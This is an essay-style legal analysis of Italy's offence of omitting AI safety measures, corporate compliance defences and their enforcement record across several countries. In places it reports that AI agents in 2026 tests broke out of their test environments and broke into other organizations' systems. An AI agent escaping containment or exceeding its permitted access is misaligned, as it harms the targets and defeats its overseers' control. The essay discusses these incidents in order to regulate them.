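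The final version is more lenient towards professional users than the draft, which covered gross negligence by both developers and users. Rinaldini reports that the final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. If this is the only rule that applies to users, a hospital manager could be guilty of switching off the bed's alarms to save on night staff, but not of carelessly forgetting to put anyone in charge of them. The change makes sense for small deployers that cannot inspect the technology, but it is odd to excuse gross negligence in oversight, since that is the precaution most within a deployer's control.

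### Penalties for individuals

The table shows the prison terms. The terms for gross negligence follow from a reduction of between one-sixth and one-third.

| Conduct | Danger to a person's life or safety | Danger to state security |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting measures intentionally | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Omitting measures through gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
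| Altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The draft set the same prison terms for danger to public safety as for danger to state security. According to NT+ Diritto, the published decree puts danger to public safety in the lower sentencing range. The difference matters for an AI system that controls a power grid or a water supply, because a failure could endanger thousands of people without threatening the state.

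The offence of altering a system applies mainly to outsiders. The drafters thought it would be illogical to punish a developer who fails to prevent tampering but not the person who tampers. This offence requires intent, so it does little to address harm caused by AI agents. If an agent broke into a hospital and changed the settings of a diagnostic system, no human would have intended the alteration, and the prosecutor would face the same problem as under hacking law.

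### A human crime without human intent to harm

The explanatory report describes the criminal provisions as aimed at human omissions, not at the AI system. The prosecutor has to show that someone omitted a safeguard, but not that anyone intended the harm. The AI system's behaviour is then evidence of danger, and nobody has to decide whether the system intended anything.

The offence also fills a gap in Decree 231. If the turning bed had killed a patient, individuals could already have been guilty of negligent homicide. But the decree makes companies liable for negligent deaths only when they result from breaches of workplace safety law. A defective bed mainly endangers patients, so the manufacturer might have escaped liability under the decree.

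Rinaldini expects article 8, the rule on unidentified offenders, to be particularly relevant because many people inside and outside a company may share responsibility for a safeguard. The rule is much more useful for this offence than for hacking by an AI agent, since only a human can be guilty of omitting a safeguard.

The offence still does not solve every problem of shared responsibility. Suppose one engineer misread a test result, a second assumed someone else had checked it, and a manager approved the bed based on an incomplete summary. Each made an ordinary mistake, and only the combination was disastrous. A court might conclude that the company was grossly negligent but that no individual was, in which case there would be no predicate offence. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind. Italy has made it easier to find a crime by an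 individual, but the company's liability still requires one.

### When the company is liable

Under article 25-vicies, a company can be liable if a senior person or someone under their direction commits the offence in its interest or to its advantage. This requirement seems odd for a negligent offence, since no company benefits from a trapped patient. Italian courts have already addressed the problem in workplace accident cases. In its 2014 judgment on a fatal fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, the Court of Cassation held that the interest or advantage must come from the careless conduct, not from the accident.

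Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, a November 2026 article on the new law, applies similar reasoning to AI. A company may benefit from an omission by spending less on safety checks, employing fewer people or getting the system to market sooner. In the example, the bed manufacturer gained three months of sales. The article adds that a company does not automatically escape liability by outsourcing the technical work.

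This requirement should be easy to meet in most serious cases, because safety measures nearly always cost money or take time. It is harder to meet when a mistake saved nothing. If an engineer fitted the sensor but connected it wrongly, the company still paid for the precaution, so a prosecutor would have to look for a saving elsewhere, such as a final inspection that the company skipped.

The company can still defend itself if it had a suitable organizational model and applied it. Il Sole 24 Ore predicts that the company's fault will consist of an unlawful policy if the offence was intentional, and of organizational failings if it was grossly negligent. It expects this fault to be almost identical to the individual's, which would make the defence difficult. For example, if senior managers knowingly sold a bed without a vital sensor, the company will struggle to show that its safety system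 worked. The defence is more promising if the manufacturer required an independent safety test and the head of development forged the result.

Rinaldini advises companies to start by listing the AI systems they develop or use and checking which are high-risk. A company with no high-risk systems can record that finding and may not need new procedures. The others should assign clear responsibilities, check their suppliers and keep records of safety decisions.

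### The fine

Decree 231 expresses most fines in units. For the new offence, the court must impose between 600 and 1,000 units, each worth between €258 and €1,549. Before any reductions, the fine therefore ranges from €154,800 (600 × €258) to €1,549,000 (1,000 × €1,549).

The court sets the number of units mainly by the seriousness of the offence and the company's degree of responsibility, and the value of each unit by the company's financial position. A very large company would probably face the highest unit value, so its fine would be between about €929,000 and €1.55 million. If the company compensates the victims and adopts a suitable organizational model before the trial opens, the court reduces the fine by between half and two-thirds, to at most about €775,000.

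The drafters placed this fine near the top of the decree's scale and compared it with the fines for fatal workplace accidents. The fine is severe by the standards of Decree 231, but its maximum is less than 0.02% of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A small manufacturer with a turnover of €20 million would pay between €154,800 and €258,000 even at the lowest unit value, or roughly 0.8% to 1.3% of its turnover.

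Italy had recently tied fines to turnover for companies that breach EU sanctions, for example by trading in banned goods. Legislative Decree 211/2025 sets these fines at between 0.5% and 5% of turnover, depending on the offence, or €50 million to €500 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The two kinds of offence are treated differently because an EU directive required high maximum fines for sanctions offences and no directive did so for omitted AI safety measures. But the difference is hard to defend on the merits, because an unsafe AI system can endanger lives and the companies most able to build dangerous systems are often very large.

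The court must also confiscate any profit from the offence, which for an omission includes the costs the company avoided. This amount could exceed the fine if the company saved a great deal. The saving from omitting a sensor can be calculated from the sensor's price, but the value of launching an AI system three months early may be hard to calculate because it depends on what competitors and customers would have done.

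### The bans

A court can also restrict a company's activities. For this offence it can:

- suspend or revoke authorizations, licences or concessions connected with the offence;
- bar the company from contracting with public bodies;
- exclude it from public grants, loans and other subsidies, and revoke those it already has;
- forbid it to advertise its goods or services.

Decree 231 also has a ban on carrying on the business itself, but the drafters left it out of article 25-vicies. They thought paralysing a company completely would be disproportionate and preferred measures directed at the part of the business connected with the offence. Under the decree's general rules, a court can normally impose the remaining bans only if the company has offended repeatedly or made a substantial profit. If the court relies on the profit and the offender was a junior employee, it must also find that serious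 organizational failings led to the offence.

For some companies, these bans would matter far more than the fine. The bed manufacturer sells to hospitals, many of them public, so a ban on public contracts could lose it most of its Italian customers. That ban would have less effect on a developer that sells subscriptions to private businesses. An advertising ban would affect the developer more, but would not by itself require it to make its system safer or stop using the system.

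### Would the offence cover an AI agent in a laboratory?

The 2026 break-ins began while companies were training and testing general-purpose agents. At first sight, article 437-bis seems to suit such cases because it expressly covers design and training. The developer of the turning bed could be liable for a dangerous trial before selling any beds.

The main obstacle to applying the offence is that the system must be high-risk. The purpose of OpenAI's agents, finding and exploiting software weaknesses in a test, is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the agents were not part of a regulated product. An agent that can write software, answer email and search the internet does not become high-risk merely because someone could use it to operate a power station. If a company adapts a general-purpose agent to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, that company, and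 generally not the original developer, becomes responsible for a high-risk system under the AI Act.

A prosecutor would also have to show a concrete danger. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but nothing in the published facts suggests that it put anyone's life at risk. A break-in at a hospital or a defence ministry might meet this requirement, but the agent's purpose would be the same. The offence might therefore not apply even if a general-purpose agent escaped from a test and endangered patients.

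It is also unclear whether such an agent has malfunctioned. OpenAI's agents pursued the test's goal persistently and with considerable skill. A prosecutor could argue that any system that breaks out of its test environment has malfunctioned, since its developer did not want it to break out. The safer argument would be that human oversight was missing, which Rinaldini treats as an independent ground. The explanatory report makes that independence less clear by describing both kinds of measure as ways to prevent alterations in how a system works.

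A purpose-based label works well for beds and recruitment software, whose dangers follow from how they are used, but badly for a general-purpose agent, whose dangers depend more on what it can do and what it can reach. The AI Act's separate category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is much closer to the systems involved in the 2026 break-ins. If Italy wants its offence to cover AI laboratories, it should extend article 437-bis to those models and add serious damage to computer systems to the list of dangers.

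### Are the duties clear enough?

Technology companies objected to the offence before it became law. In July 2026, a month before it disclosed a break-in by its own AI agents, Meta sent its criticisms to the Chamber of Deputies in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*. Meta mainly complained that the draft did not define "suitable" measures. It argued that a judge would decide after the event what the developer should have done, without a recognized technical standard and perhaps without technical knowledge. Developers could not know in advance how to comply, and courts might reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

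Meta also objects that an engineer could face prison in Italy for conduct that is lawful in the other 26 EU countries. It wants criminal liability only for people who breach a specific AI Act duty that applies to their role and who actually control the relevant part of the system. The control requirement has merit, because an importer, for example, cannot redesign the product it imports.

Parts of the submission overstate the case. It cites prison terms of up to ten years for omitting safety measures, but the draft set that maximum for altering a system and a maximum of eight years for an omission. It also objects that companies face the full range of bans in Decree 231, but the drafters had left out the most drastic one. Meta's concern that developers would answer for every malicious use of a general-purpose system is exaggerated too, since the offence covers missing safeguards in high-risk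 systems and requires a causal link to the danger.

The vagueness objection is more serious, especially at present. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least 2 December 2027. These duties, which cover matters such as risk management and human oversight, are the obvious source for deciding which measures Italian law requires. The draft referred to safety measures "previste" (laid down), which suggests that they should come from an existing rule. Until the EU duties apply, a defendant can argue that no rule laid down the missing measure. The prosecution could reply that other safety laws and ordinary engineering practice already required it, which is a good answer for a medical device but a much weaker one for recruitment software.

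Rinaldini supports limiting the offence to high-risk systems and concrete dangers, but worries about how courts will interpret gross negligence. Even a careful developer may be unable to predict how a complex system will behave. If judges inferred gross negligence from the failure itself, they would in effect impose strict liability, contrary to the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the safety measures should be judged against typical kinds of malfunction, not the exact one that occurred.

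Legal uncertainty is a good reason to acquit a developer who chose one plausible safeguard over another, but not someone who ignored a specific warning that a bed could crush a patient. Prosecutors should start with cases where such warnings were ignored, and wait until the EU standards are in place before bringing cases that depend on disputes between experts.

The delay also weakens the decree's rules on compensation. An injured person can ask a court to order access to technical documents and can sue the defendant's insurer directly. Compliance with the AI Act does not by itself rule out liability, but if the defendant breached a duty under the Act, the court can presume that the breach caused the harm. This presumption would help a patient who cannot explain why an AI system failed, but claimants can make little use of it against developers of high-risk systems until the relevant duties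 apply.

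## How often these laws are enforced, and how the defence fares

Italy's offence of omitting AI safety measures has been in force for about two months, so it is too early to judge its results. Prosecutors seldom use the older laws, and large companies usually settle. Very few known cases ended with a court acquitting a company because it had tried hard enough to prevent the crime.

### Bribery cases in Britain

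Failing to prevent bribery has been an offence since July 2011. O'Sullivan lists two early convictions, of the construction consultancy Sweett Group in 2016 and of Skansen in 2018. The oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty to seven counts of failing to prevent bribery in October 2021, according to Mondaq's *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*. The commodity trader Glencore pleaded guilty in 2022 to both bribery and failing to prevent it. Its £276 million penalty was a record, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026). Of these four companies, only Skansen argued to a jury that its procedures were adequate, and the jury rejected that defence.

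Other large cases ended in deferred prosecution agreements, which a judge must approve. In 2020, after an investigation that covered more than 30.5 million documents, Airbus agreed to pay €991 million in Britain as part of a €3.6 billion settlement with several countries. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the most complex British corruption cases, then reached a few smaller agreements, but none for five years after 2021.

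That gap ended on 1 May 2026 with a case about Ultra Electronics' business in Oman and Algeria. The company, which makes electronic systems for defence and aerospace, accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery and agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. Ultra had reported its suspicions in 2018, so the process took eight years even for a company that came forward, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes. By then Ultra had new owners and a rebuilt compliance system, which HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* treats as important to the outcome.

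The settlement, the Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026), contains no finding against any individual. Ultra accepted blame for its organization although no court had convicted anyone of paying the bribes. In practice, prosecutors can already resolve a case against a company without first convicting a person, though they must still allege that a person committed a crime.

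Britain has few prosecutors for cases of this size. The Serious Fraud Office had about 40 criminal cases in the year to March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report*. Its bribery prosecution over the company London Mining collapsed in February 2026. The office's old document-search software had missed nearly 600,000 items, Mayer Brown (2026) reports.

In 2025 the SFO charged an insurance broking firm with failing to prevent bribery, over alleged payments to officials in Ecuador (DLA Piper, 2025). A second jury may eventually consider what "adequate procedures" means in this case.

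### Tax evasion, fraud and manslaughter

The offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion came into force on 30 September 2017, but nobody faced a charge under it for almost eight years. The first defendant was the accountancy firm Bennett Verby, which appeared in court in August 2025 over an alleged fraud involving research tax credits. Mayer Brown (2025) gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027.

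The tax authority, HMRC, publishes regular figures on this offence. By the end of 2025 it had decided to charge in one case, had 11 live investigations and 32 possible cases under review, and had rejected another 126, about three-quarters of the 170 total, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026). By July 2026 it had 13 live investigations, according to White's *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud* (2026).

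The fraud offence has produced no reported prosecution or settlement in nearly a year, according to Trowers & Hamlins. This is unsurprising because the offence covers only fraud committed since September 2025 and fraud investigations are slow. Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* adds that many companies strengthened their controls before the law took effect, which may have reduced early breaches. Both explanations are plausible, and the lack of cases doesn't show which matters more.

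Prosecutors may also prefer to charge the company with the crime itself, which they can now do if a senior manager took part. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) says this will often be the easier way to get a conviction, because prosecutors need not prove that the manager meant to benefit the company and can use a much wider range of offences. Prosecutions for failure to prevent fraud may therefore remain rare even if prosecutors pursue more companies for fraud, and will mostly involve offenders who were junior or outside the company.

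There have been a few dozen convictions for corporate manslaughter since 2008, mostly of small and medium-sized firms. The first was of Cotswold Geotechnical, a soil-testing company with eight employees. A court fined it £385,000 in 2011 after a trial pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. In a company of that size, the director who decides how to organize the work may also be on the site. Prosecutors had much more difficulty with a large hospital trust, which they charged over a patient's death after surgery. The judge ended the trial in January 2016 for lack of evidence.

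### Italy, Switzerland, Germany and Australia

Decree 231 has been in force since 2001, but Italian cases are hard to count because a case against a company usually forms part of a case against an individual. Prosecutors have also differed over whether to proceed against the company. In one case, they pursued only the legal representative of several companies for offences against the public administration. The Court of Cassation held, in a judgment published in January 2026, that prosecutors must investigate the company if they have enough evidence to do so, as Protiviti explains.

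*Impregilo* remains the best-known Italian acquittal based on the quality of a company's organization, but companies more often have a chance of succeeding on other grounds. In another recent case that Protiviti describes, the lower courts had held a cooperative liable for illegal waste handling by its legal representative. The Court of Cassation upheld the cooperative's appeal because the appeal court had merely assumed that the cooperative saved money by not obtaining permits. The judges had to establish that the offence was part of the cooperative's operations and brought it a tangible benefit.

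Switzerland's article 102 dates from 2003. PostFinance's acquittal under it likewise had nothing to do with good organization. In January 2025 the Federal Criminal Court convicted the commodity trader Trafigura of failing to prevent bribery in Angola. It fined the company 3 million francs, out of a legal maximum of 5 million, and ordered it to surrender about $145 million in gains. Swiss prosecutors resolve many other cases by penalty order, a written decision they issue themselves, which becomes final if the company does not object.

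The German penalty for Volkswagen had a similar structure. The company had sold millions of diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined it €1 billion for inadequate supervision in its engine development department. Only €5 million of this was punishment, the maximum for negligent supervision. The other €995 million removed the economic benefit Volkswagen had gained from selling the cars. Volkswagen accepted the decision, so no court examined what proper supervision of the engineers would have involved.

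German law has no formal compliance defence, but a company that supervised its staff properly has not breached section 130. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that an effective compliance system can reduce a company's fine, and that courts may consider improvements made after the offence.

Australia's corporate culture rule still has no enforcement record. The Australian Parliament has added an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, modelled on Britain's. It has been in force since September 2024.

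### Eleven companies in thirty years

By far the best figures come from the United States. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received a lower culpability score for having an effective compliance and ethics programme.

The success rate was still only 0.5% among the 2,421 organizations whose fines the courts calculated under the guidelines. This group is the more useful comparison because the fine rules exclude most environmental, food and drug, and export offences, and a judge need not apply them to an organization that cannot pay.

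Nearly 90% of the organizations could claim no credit because they had no compliance programme of any kind, while 398 had one. In 58% of the cases under the fine rules, managers had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, or staff with substantial authority had widely tolerated it.

Seven of the 11 successful organizations also received a higher score because managers were involved in the offence or tolerated it, and none of the 11 had reported it to the authorities. Six had fewer than 50 employees. The records give too little detail about their programmes to show why the courts approved them, so other companies can learn little from their success.

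Newer figures are similar. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, none of the roughly 31 organizations whose fines courts calculated under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024 received the credit, and one of 36 did in fiscal year 2025. But the share of sentenced organizations with a compliance programme rose from less than a fifth each year before 2018 to 58% in fiscal year 2021. If that share has stayed high, the typical convicted company now has a programme that courts do not consider effective.

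In the largest recent American case, TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to offences that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. For more than six years, its automated system had not monitored about 92% of its transactions by value, and three criminal networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts. The bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion, including roughly $1.9 billion in the criminal case. Because the poor state of the controls was part of the crime, the bank had little room to argue that they were adequate.

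### The figures side by side

A dash marks a missing figure.

| Law | In force since | Live investigations | Convictions | Settlements | Largest or best-known penalty | Record of the compliance defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK failure to prevent bribery | 2011 | – | At least 4 companies by 2022 | Most of the SFO's 13 deferred prosecution agreements to May 2026 | Airbus, €991 million (2020) | No known success; failed in *Skansen* (2018) |
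| UK failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion | 2017 | 13 (July 2026) | None; first trial due September 2027 | None | None | Untested |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | 2025 | – | None reported by summer 2026 | None reported by summer 2026 | None | Untested |
| UK corporate manslaughter | 2008 | – | A few dozen | – | – | No separate defence |
| Italian Decree 231 | 2001 | – | – | – | – | Rare success; *Impregilo* (2022) |
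| Article 102, Swiss Criminal Code | 2003 | – | Several, including Trafigura (2025) | – | Trafigura, 3 million francs plus about $145 million (2025) | – |
| Section 130, German Administrative Offences Act | 1970s | – | Not applicable: administrative fines | – | Volkswagen, €1 billion (2018) | Can reduce the fine |
| Australian corporate culture rule | About 25 years ago | – | None through trial to judgment | – | – | Untested |
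| US Sentencing Guidelines | 1991 | – | 4,946 (fiscal 1992–2021); 110 (fiscal 2025) | 14 (fiscal 2023) | TD Bank, about $1.9 billion in the criminal case (2024) | Lower score for 11 of 2,421 (fiscal 1992–2021), none of about 31 (fiscal 2024), 1 of 36 (fiscal 2025) |

The total of 13 British deferred prosecution agreements comes from Warlow (2026), *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics*. Some of these agreements concerned fraud or false accounting rather than bribery.

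### Why the counts mislead

The table does not show how much a compliance defence helps companies, because the cases that reach court are not a fair sample. Suppose ten companies discover that an employee has paid a bribe. Four had good controls, so the prosecutor decides not to charge them. The other six had poor controls and are convicted. The defence has then failed in every case that reached court, even though it kept four of the ten companies from being charged.

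Nobody knows how many companies belong in the first group. HMRC may have rejected some of its 126 possible cases because the company's procedures were sound. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to organizations being prosecuted, and their figures are consistent with this. Testing it would require knowing how common such programmes were among similar companies that committed offences but escaped charges.

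Company size also distorts the enforcement figures. About 70% of the organizations sentenced in the United States over the thirty years had fewer than 50 employees, and in fiscal year 2025 the share was still 66%. A high share is expected because small companies far outnumber large ones, but they are also easier to investigate, have less money for a long defence and are less likely to have a written programme. The median American fine over the thirty years was $100,000, but a few very large penalties raised the average to more than $9 million.

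The largest companies often do not appear in these figures. The Sentencing Commission counts only sentenced organizations, so it leaves out companies that receive deferred prosecution agreements, as well as those that receive non-prosecution agreements, under which the authorities never file charges. The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) has asked the Commission to include both types of agreement. Public Citizen counted only 14 in fiscal year 2023, but argues that prosecutors overuse them for the biggest companies. If a large company receives one because it has a fairly good programme, that success does not appear in the sentencing data.

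Finally, the numbers depend on the prosecutors. In Germany, state authorities have wide discretion over whether to fine a company under section 130. In Italy, a company's chances of being charged depended partly on whether the local prosecutor thought of it as a possible defendant. A change of director or budget at the SFO can affect the British figures more than any change in how companies behave. Although these figures give a fair idea of how often a company must defend its organization in court, they are a poor measure of how well companies prevent crime.

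### Settlements instead of rulings

The OECD, which monitors how countries enforce their foreign bribery laws, reported in 2019 that nearly 80% of foreign bribery cases concluded since 1999 had ended without a full trial. Trials are also rare for companies accused of other crimes. In the United States, 93% of the organizations sentenced over a thirty-year period had pleaded guilty. In fiscal year 2025, nine of 110 organizations went before a jury.

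Both sides have good reasons to settle. The company avoids years of bad publicity and, if it obtains a deferred prosecution agreement, a conviction that could exclude it from public contracts. The prosecutor avoids the risk of another result like London Mining. British policy now encourages settlement. According to DLA Piper, the SFO stated in 2025 that a company that promptly reports suspected wrongdoing and cooperates fully can expect to be invited to negotiate such an agreement, barring exceptional circumstances. A company that did not report itself may still be invited if it cooperates well afterwards.

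This approach uncovers more cases, but the legal standard remains vague because companies that settle do not contest it. After 15 years of the *Bribery Act 2010*, British companies have several accounts of inadequate procedures to learn from, but courts have described hardly any adequate ones.

Settlements can also leave doubt about whether the underlying crime took place. Mondaq notes a longstanding criticism that the SFO has struggled to follow companies' admissions with successful prosecutions of the individuals involved. Six former Glencore employees are due to stand trial in October 2027. Acquittals after a company has settled show that a company may find it cheaper to admit to a crime than to make the prosecutor prove it. They do not prove that the company was innocent, since a jury may only doubt that a particular defendant was involved.

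### Do monitors and reform terms work?

Most settlements require the company to improve its controls. The prosecutor may also require a monitor, an outside expert whom the company pays to check its progress and report to the authorities. TD Bank had to accept one for three years. Courts can impose similar reforms after a conviction. Since 2000, American courts have ordered about a fifth of sentenced organizations to set up an effective compliance programme.

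There is little good evidence that these measures prevent further crime. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no way to measure whether its agreements reduced corporate crime. The department said in 2022 that 10% to 20% of its large corporate criminal settlements involved companies with an earlier criminal settlement. Grilli and colleagues found that about 21% of sentenced organizations had some earlier misconduct, including civil and administrative cases. Only 2.4% received a higher score for it, because the guidelines count only similar and fairly recent misconduct.

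These rates of repeat offending do not show that monitors fail. Prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least, so such companies might reoffend more often than others even if every monitor helped. Large companies also have more employees who could commit a crime and more regulators who might discover it. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without monitors.

Two cases show how reform terms can fail. Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, with no independent monitor, in January 2021 after employees deceived regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight, and four months later the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to implement an adequate compliance programme. The department later agreed to drop the charge, and a judge dismissed the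 case in November 2025. The Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson had a monitor under its 2019 agreement over bribery, but it still had to plead guilty in 2023 and pay another $206 million because it had not given prosecutors all the evidence it had promised.

Both agreements relied on the prosecutor's willingness to reopen the case. The SFO recently defended this power against a British company that breached its agreement, according to Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026). If a company believes the prosecutor will never use the power, it has little reason to do more than the minimum. Monitors are probably most useful when they can examine how controls work in practice and when breaches have quick consequences, but this is a reasonable inference from a few cases and no study has established it.

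### The Italian proposals for reform

Italy's experience led the Ministry of Justice to set up the expert group that has proposed rewriting much of Decree 231. The group finished its work in October 2025 and the ministry received the proposals that December. According to Protiviti, the aims are to remove rules that have caused difficulties and distortions in practice, encourage companies to repair the damage after an offence, and reorganize the list of crimes.

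The group would relax the causal test, make organizational fault an express element, and replace the separate rules for senior and junior offenders with a single test. Protiviti expects the single test to help with highly organized, "depersonalized" companies, where it can be difficult to attribute responsibility under the present rules. An AI developer with many specialized teams fits that description well.

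The group would make a company liable for the failure itself to adopt or properly apply a suitable organizational model, whereas *Impregilo* treated a missing model only as evidence of fault. This would simplify trials, but it could also favour paperwork, because a developer that had contained its agents well without a formal model would be in a weaker position than it is now.

In return, companies would get clearer guidance. A judge assessing a company's compliance model would have to consider industry guidelines, recognized technical standards and best practice, if these were adequate to prevent the crime, and give full reasons for departing from them. The model would need to separate responsibilities within the company, provide for training and describe the internal control system. The ministry would write simplified procedures for small and medium-sized organizations. When a company is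 hardly distinguishable from the owner who committed the crime, the court would offset one penalty against the other to avoid punishing the same person twice.

Under the most significant proposal for enforcement, a company that had adopted a model before the offence could offer to correct the model's weaknesses, repair the harmful consequences, compensate the victims and give up its profit. Doing so would extinguish its liability. This resembles a deferred prosecution agreement but is open only to companies that had made some effort beforehand. It would give an imperfect model some value, which the present defence seldom does, though a company might also adopt a weak model mainly to keep this option open.

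The group also wants the government to limit the list of crimes to those most closely connected with business and to add offences against public safety, for example in food production. That list would suit AI safety offences better than the current one. But the proposals still require that a person in the company committed a crime, so they would not cover a break-in that no human intended. By April 2026 they had not yet become a formal bill.

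### What to expect from a law for AI companies

A law for the developers of the most capable AI systems would apply to very few companies, all among the richest in the world. Judging by the enforcement record, they would usually settle, and the first court ruling on what counts as reasonable containment of AI agents might take a decade or never come. Small deployers would be more likely to face a trial. If the bed manufacturer's AI agent caused serious harm, a prosecutor could quickly establish who had given it access to the bank account, and the company would find it harder to afford years of litigation.

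Delay would be a more serious problem than in bribery cases. If a case over the July 2026 break-in took as long as Ultra's, it would end in 2034. By then the company would have replaced its models and test environments many times, so a settlement requiring it to fix the 2026 ones would be pointless. Some delay would come from the volume of evidence, since more than a thousand agents working for days leave an enormous record. A legislature should therefore give a regulator the power to order urgent safety improvements while the investigation continues.

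An AI developer might also pay much less than Volkswagen and Trafigura did. Most of what those companies had to pay was profit from the wrongdoing, and OpenAI made no obvious profit from the attack on Hugging Face. A penalty under a law modelled on the German or Swiss one might therefore consist only of the punitive part, which is at most a few million euros or francs. The American guidelines would work better because they start from the largest of the gain, the loss and an amount fixed by the seriousness of the offence, but they still depend on estimating the victim's loss. To affect a very large AI developer, the fine would have to depend on something other than profit, such as turnover.

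Cases against AI developers should be easier to find than the enforcement record suggests. Bribery is secret, and prosecutors must find a few offenders among millions of companies. There are only a handful of AI developers, so a regulator could know each company's systems in detail and require all of them to report escapes and break-ins. After the break-ins of 2026, there would be no shortage of potential cases. The difficulty would be getting the internal evidence and finding the will to act against companies whose products the government may use.

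With so few defendants, each settlement would also be unusually influential. If OpenAI agreed to have someone outside the research team approve every restart, prosecutors would probably expect the same of its competitors. The settlement would in effect set the industry standard, although only the prosecutor and one company negotiated it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every settlement to include a public account of which precautions were missing, which ones worked, and why the prosecutor considered the whole system inadequate. The judge should also hear from independent technical experts before approving a settlement. Other developers would then have definite guidance, even if no case reached a jury.

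## How companies game compliance defences

A compliance defence gives a company a reason both to prevent wrongdoing and to appear to prevent it. A judge can read an anti-bribery policy in an afternoon, but finding out whether anyone followed it can take months of reviewing emails and payments and conducting interviews, and the company controls most of that evidence. Legal scholars call a prevention system "cosmetic compliance" when it looks sound on paper but does little to prevent wrongdoing.

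Suppose the bed manufacturer can spend £20,000 a year on a written policy and an online course. For £200,000 it could also vet its sales agents and audit their commissions, which would stop more bribes. If a court cannot tell the two systems apart, the extra £180,000 does not strengthen the company's defence. It may also lose the company contracts that bribes would have won.

### Deception, drift and blame

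Some cosmetic compliance is deliberate. The manufacturer might invent attendance records for training sessions that never took place, or backdate a risk assessment to the month before the bribe. Deliberate fakery is the easiest kind to condemn, and investigators can sometimes expose it just by checking a file's creation date.

Probably more often, a real control decays. Suppose the manufacturer requires two signatures for cash withdrawals. In the first month, the second manager questions every request. After a year of finding nothing wrong, she signs the whole pile on Friday afternoons without questioning any. Nobody has lied, and the records show two signatures for every withdrawal. The directors sincerely believe that the control works, and a court that checks only for signatures will reach the same conclusion.

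A company can use its compliance system to shift blame onto others. A manufacturer might make its sales agents sign a promise every year not to pay bribes, while setting a sales target that no agent has ever met honestly. When a bribe comes to light, the manufacturer produces the signed promise and dismisses the agent. A company can similarly blame a supplier for breaching a contract clause that nobody checks. When an AI agent causes harm, the deployer can point to the developer's assurances, and the developer can point to terms of use that forbid customers to cause harm. Either might blame the engineer who was on call at the time.

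### Compliance as insurance

*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) argues that letting companies escape liability through compliance, a rule meant to make them more careful, may make them less so. A company that has bought just enough compliance to escape liability has less reason to stay careful, just as a driver with theft insurance has less reason to lock the car. This is known as moral hazard. Crimes that the law once attributed to the company are then attributed only to its "wayward" agents.

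American law in fields from environmental protection to securities reduces or removes an organization's liability if it can show "effective" compliance structures. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) found little evidence that such structures deter misconduct inside companies and growing evidence that many are window dressing. If so, the defence reduces companies' liability without reducing misconduct.

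Both arguments assume that a compliance programme earns a company leniency. American courts almost never give credit for one at sentencing, which weakens the arguments but does not refute them, because a programme may already have persuaded a prosecutor to drop the case or offer a better settlement.

### Do compliance programmes prevent wrongdoing?

In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers tested the American guidelines' assumption that ethics programmes reduce lawbreaking. They compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more of the recommended features, such as codes and training, did not have fewer violations. The researchers suspected that some programmes served to deflect blame. However, a company may adopt a programme because its safety record is bad,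 which would hide any benefit. Ethics codes also affect physical safety measures, such as machine guards, only very indirectly.

Other studies are more favourable to compliance programmes. *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), by Treviño, Weaver and colleagues, surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. Employees who thought their company's programme expressed shared values reported less misconduct and were more willing to raise problems. The results were worse where employees believed the programme existed to protect top managers from blame. The formal features of a programme mattered much less than whether leaders took it seriously and the company acted on reports. These findings are correlations between employees' opinions, and people in honest workplaces may think better of everything their employer does.

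In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied American industrial sites that had voluntarily reported their own environmental violations and committed to policing themselves. These sites later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Inspectors had shifted their attention to other sites, so closer inspection probably doesn't explain the improvement.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. McKendall and colleagues looked mainly at whether a company had the features of a compliance programme, while the favourable studies looked at whether employees believed in the programme or whether the company had taken steps that hurt it, such as reporting itself. A court should therefore give little weight to a list of policies and more to evidence that the company acted on them even when doing so hurt it.

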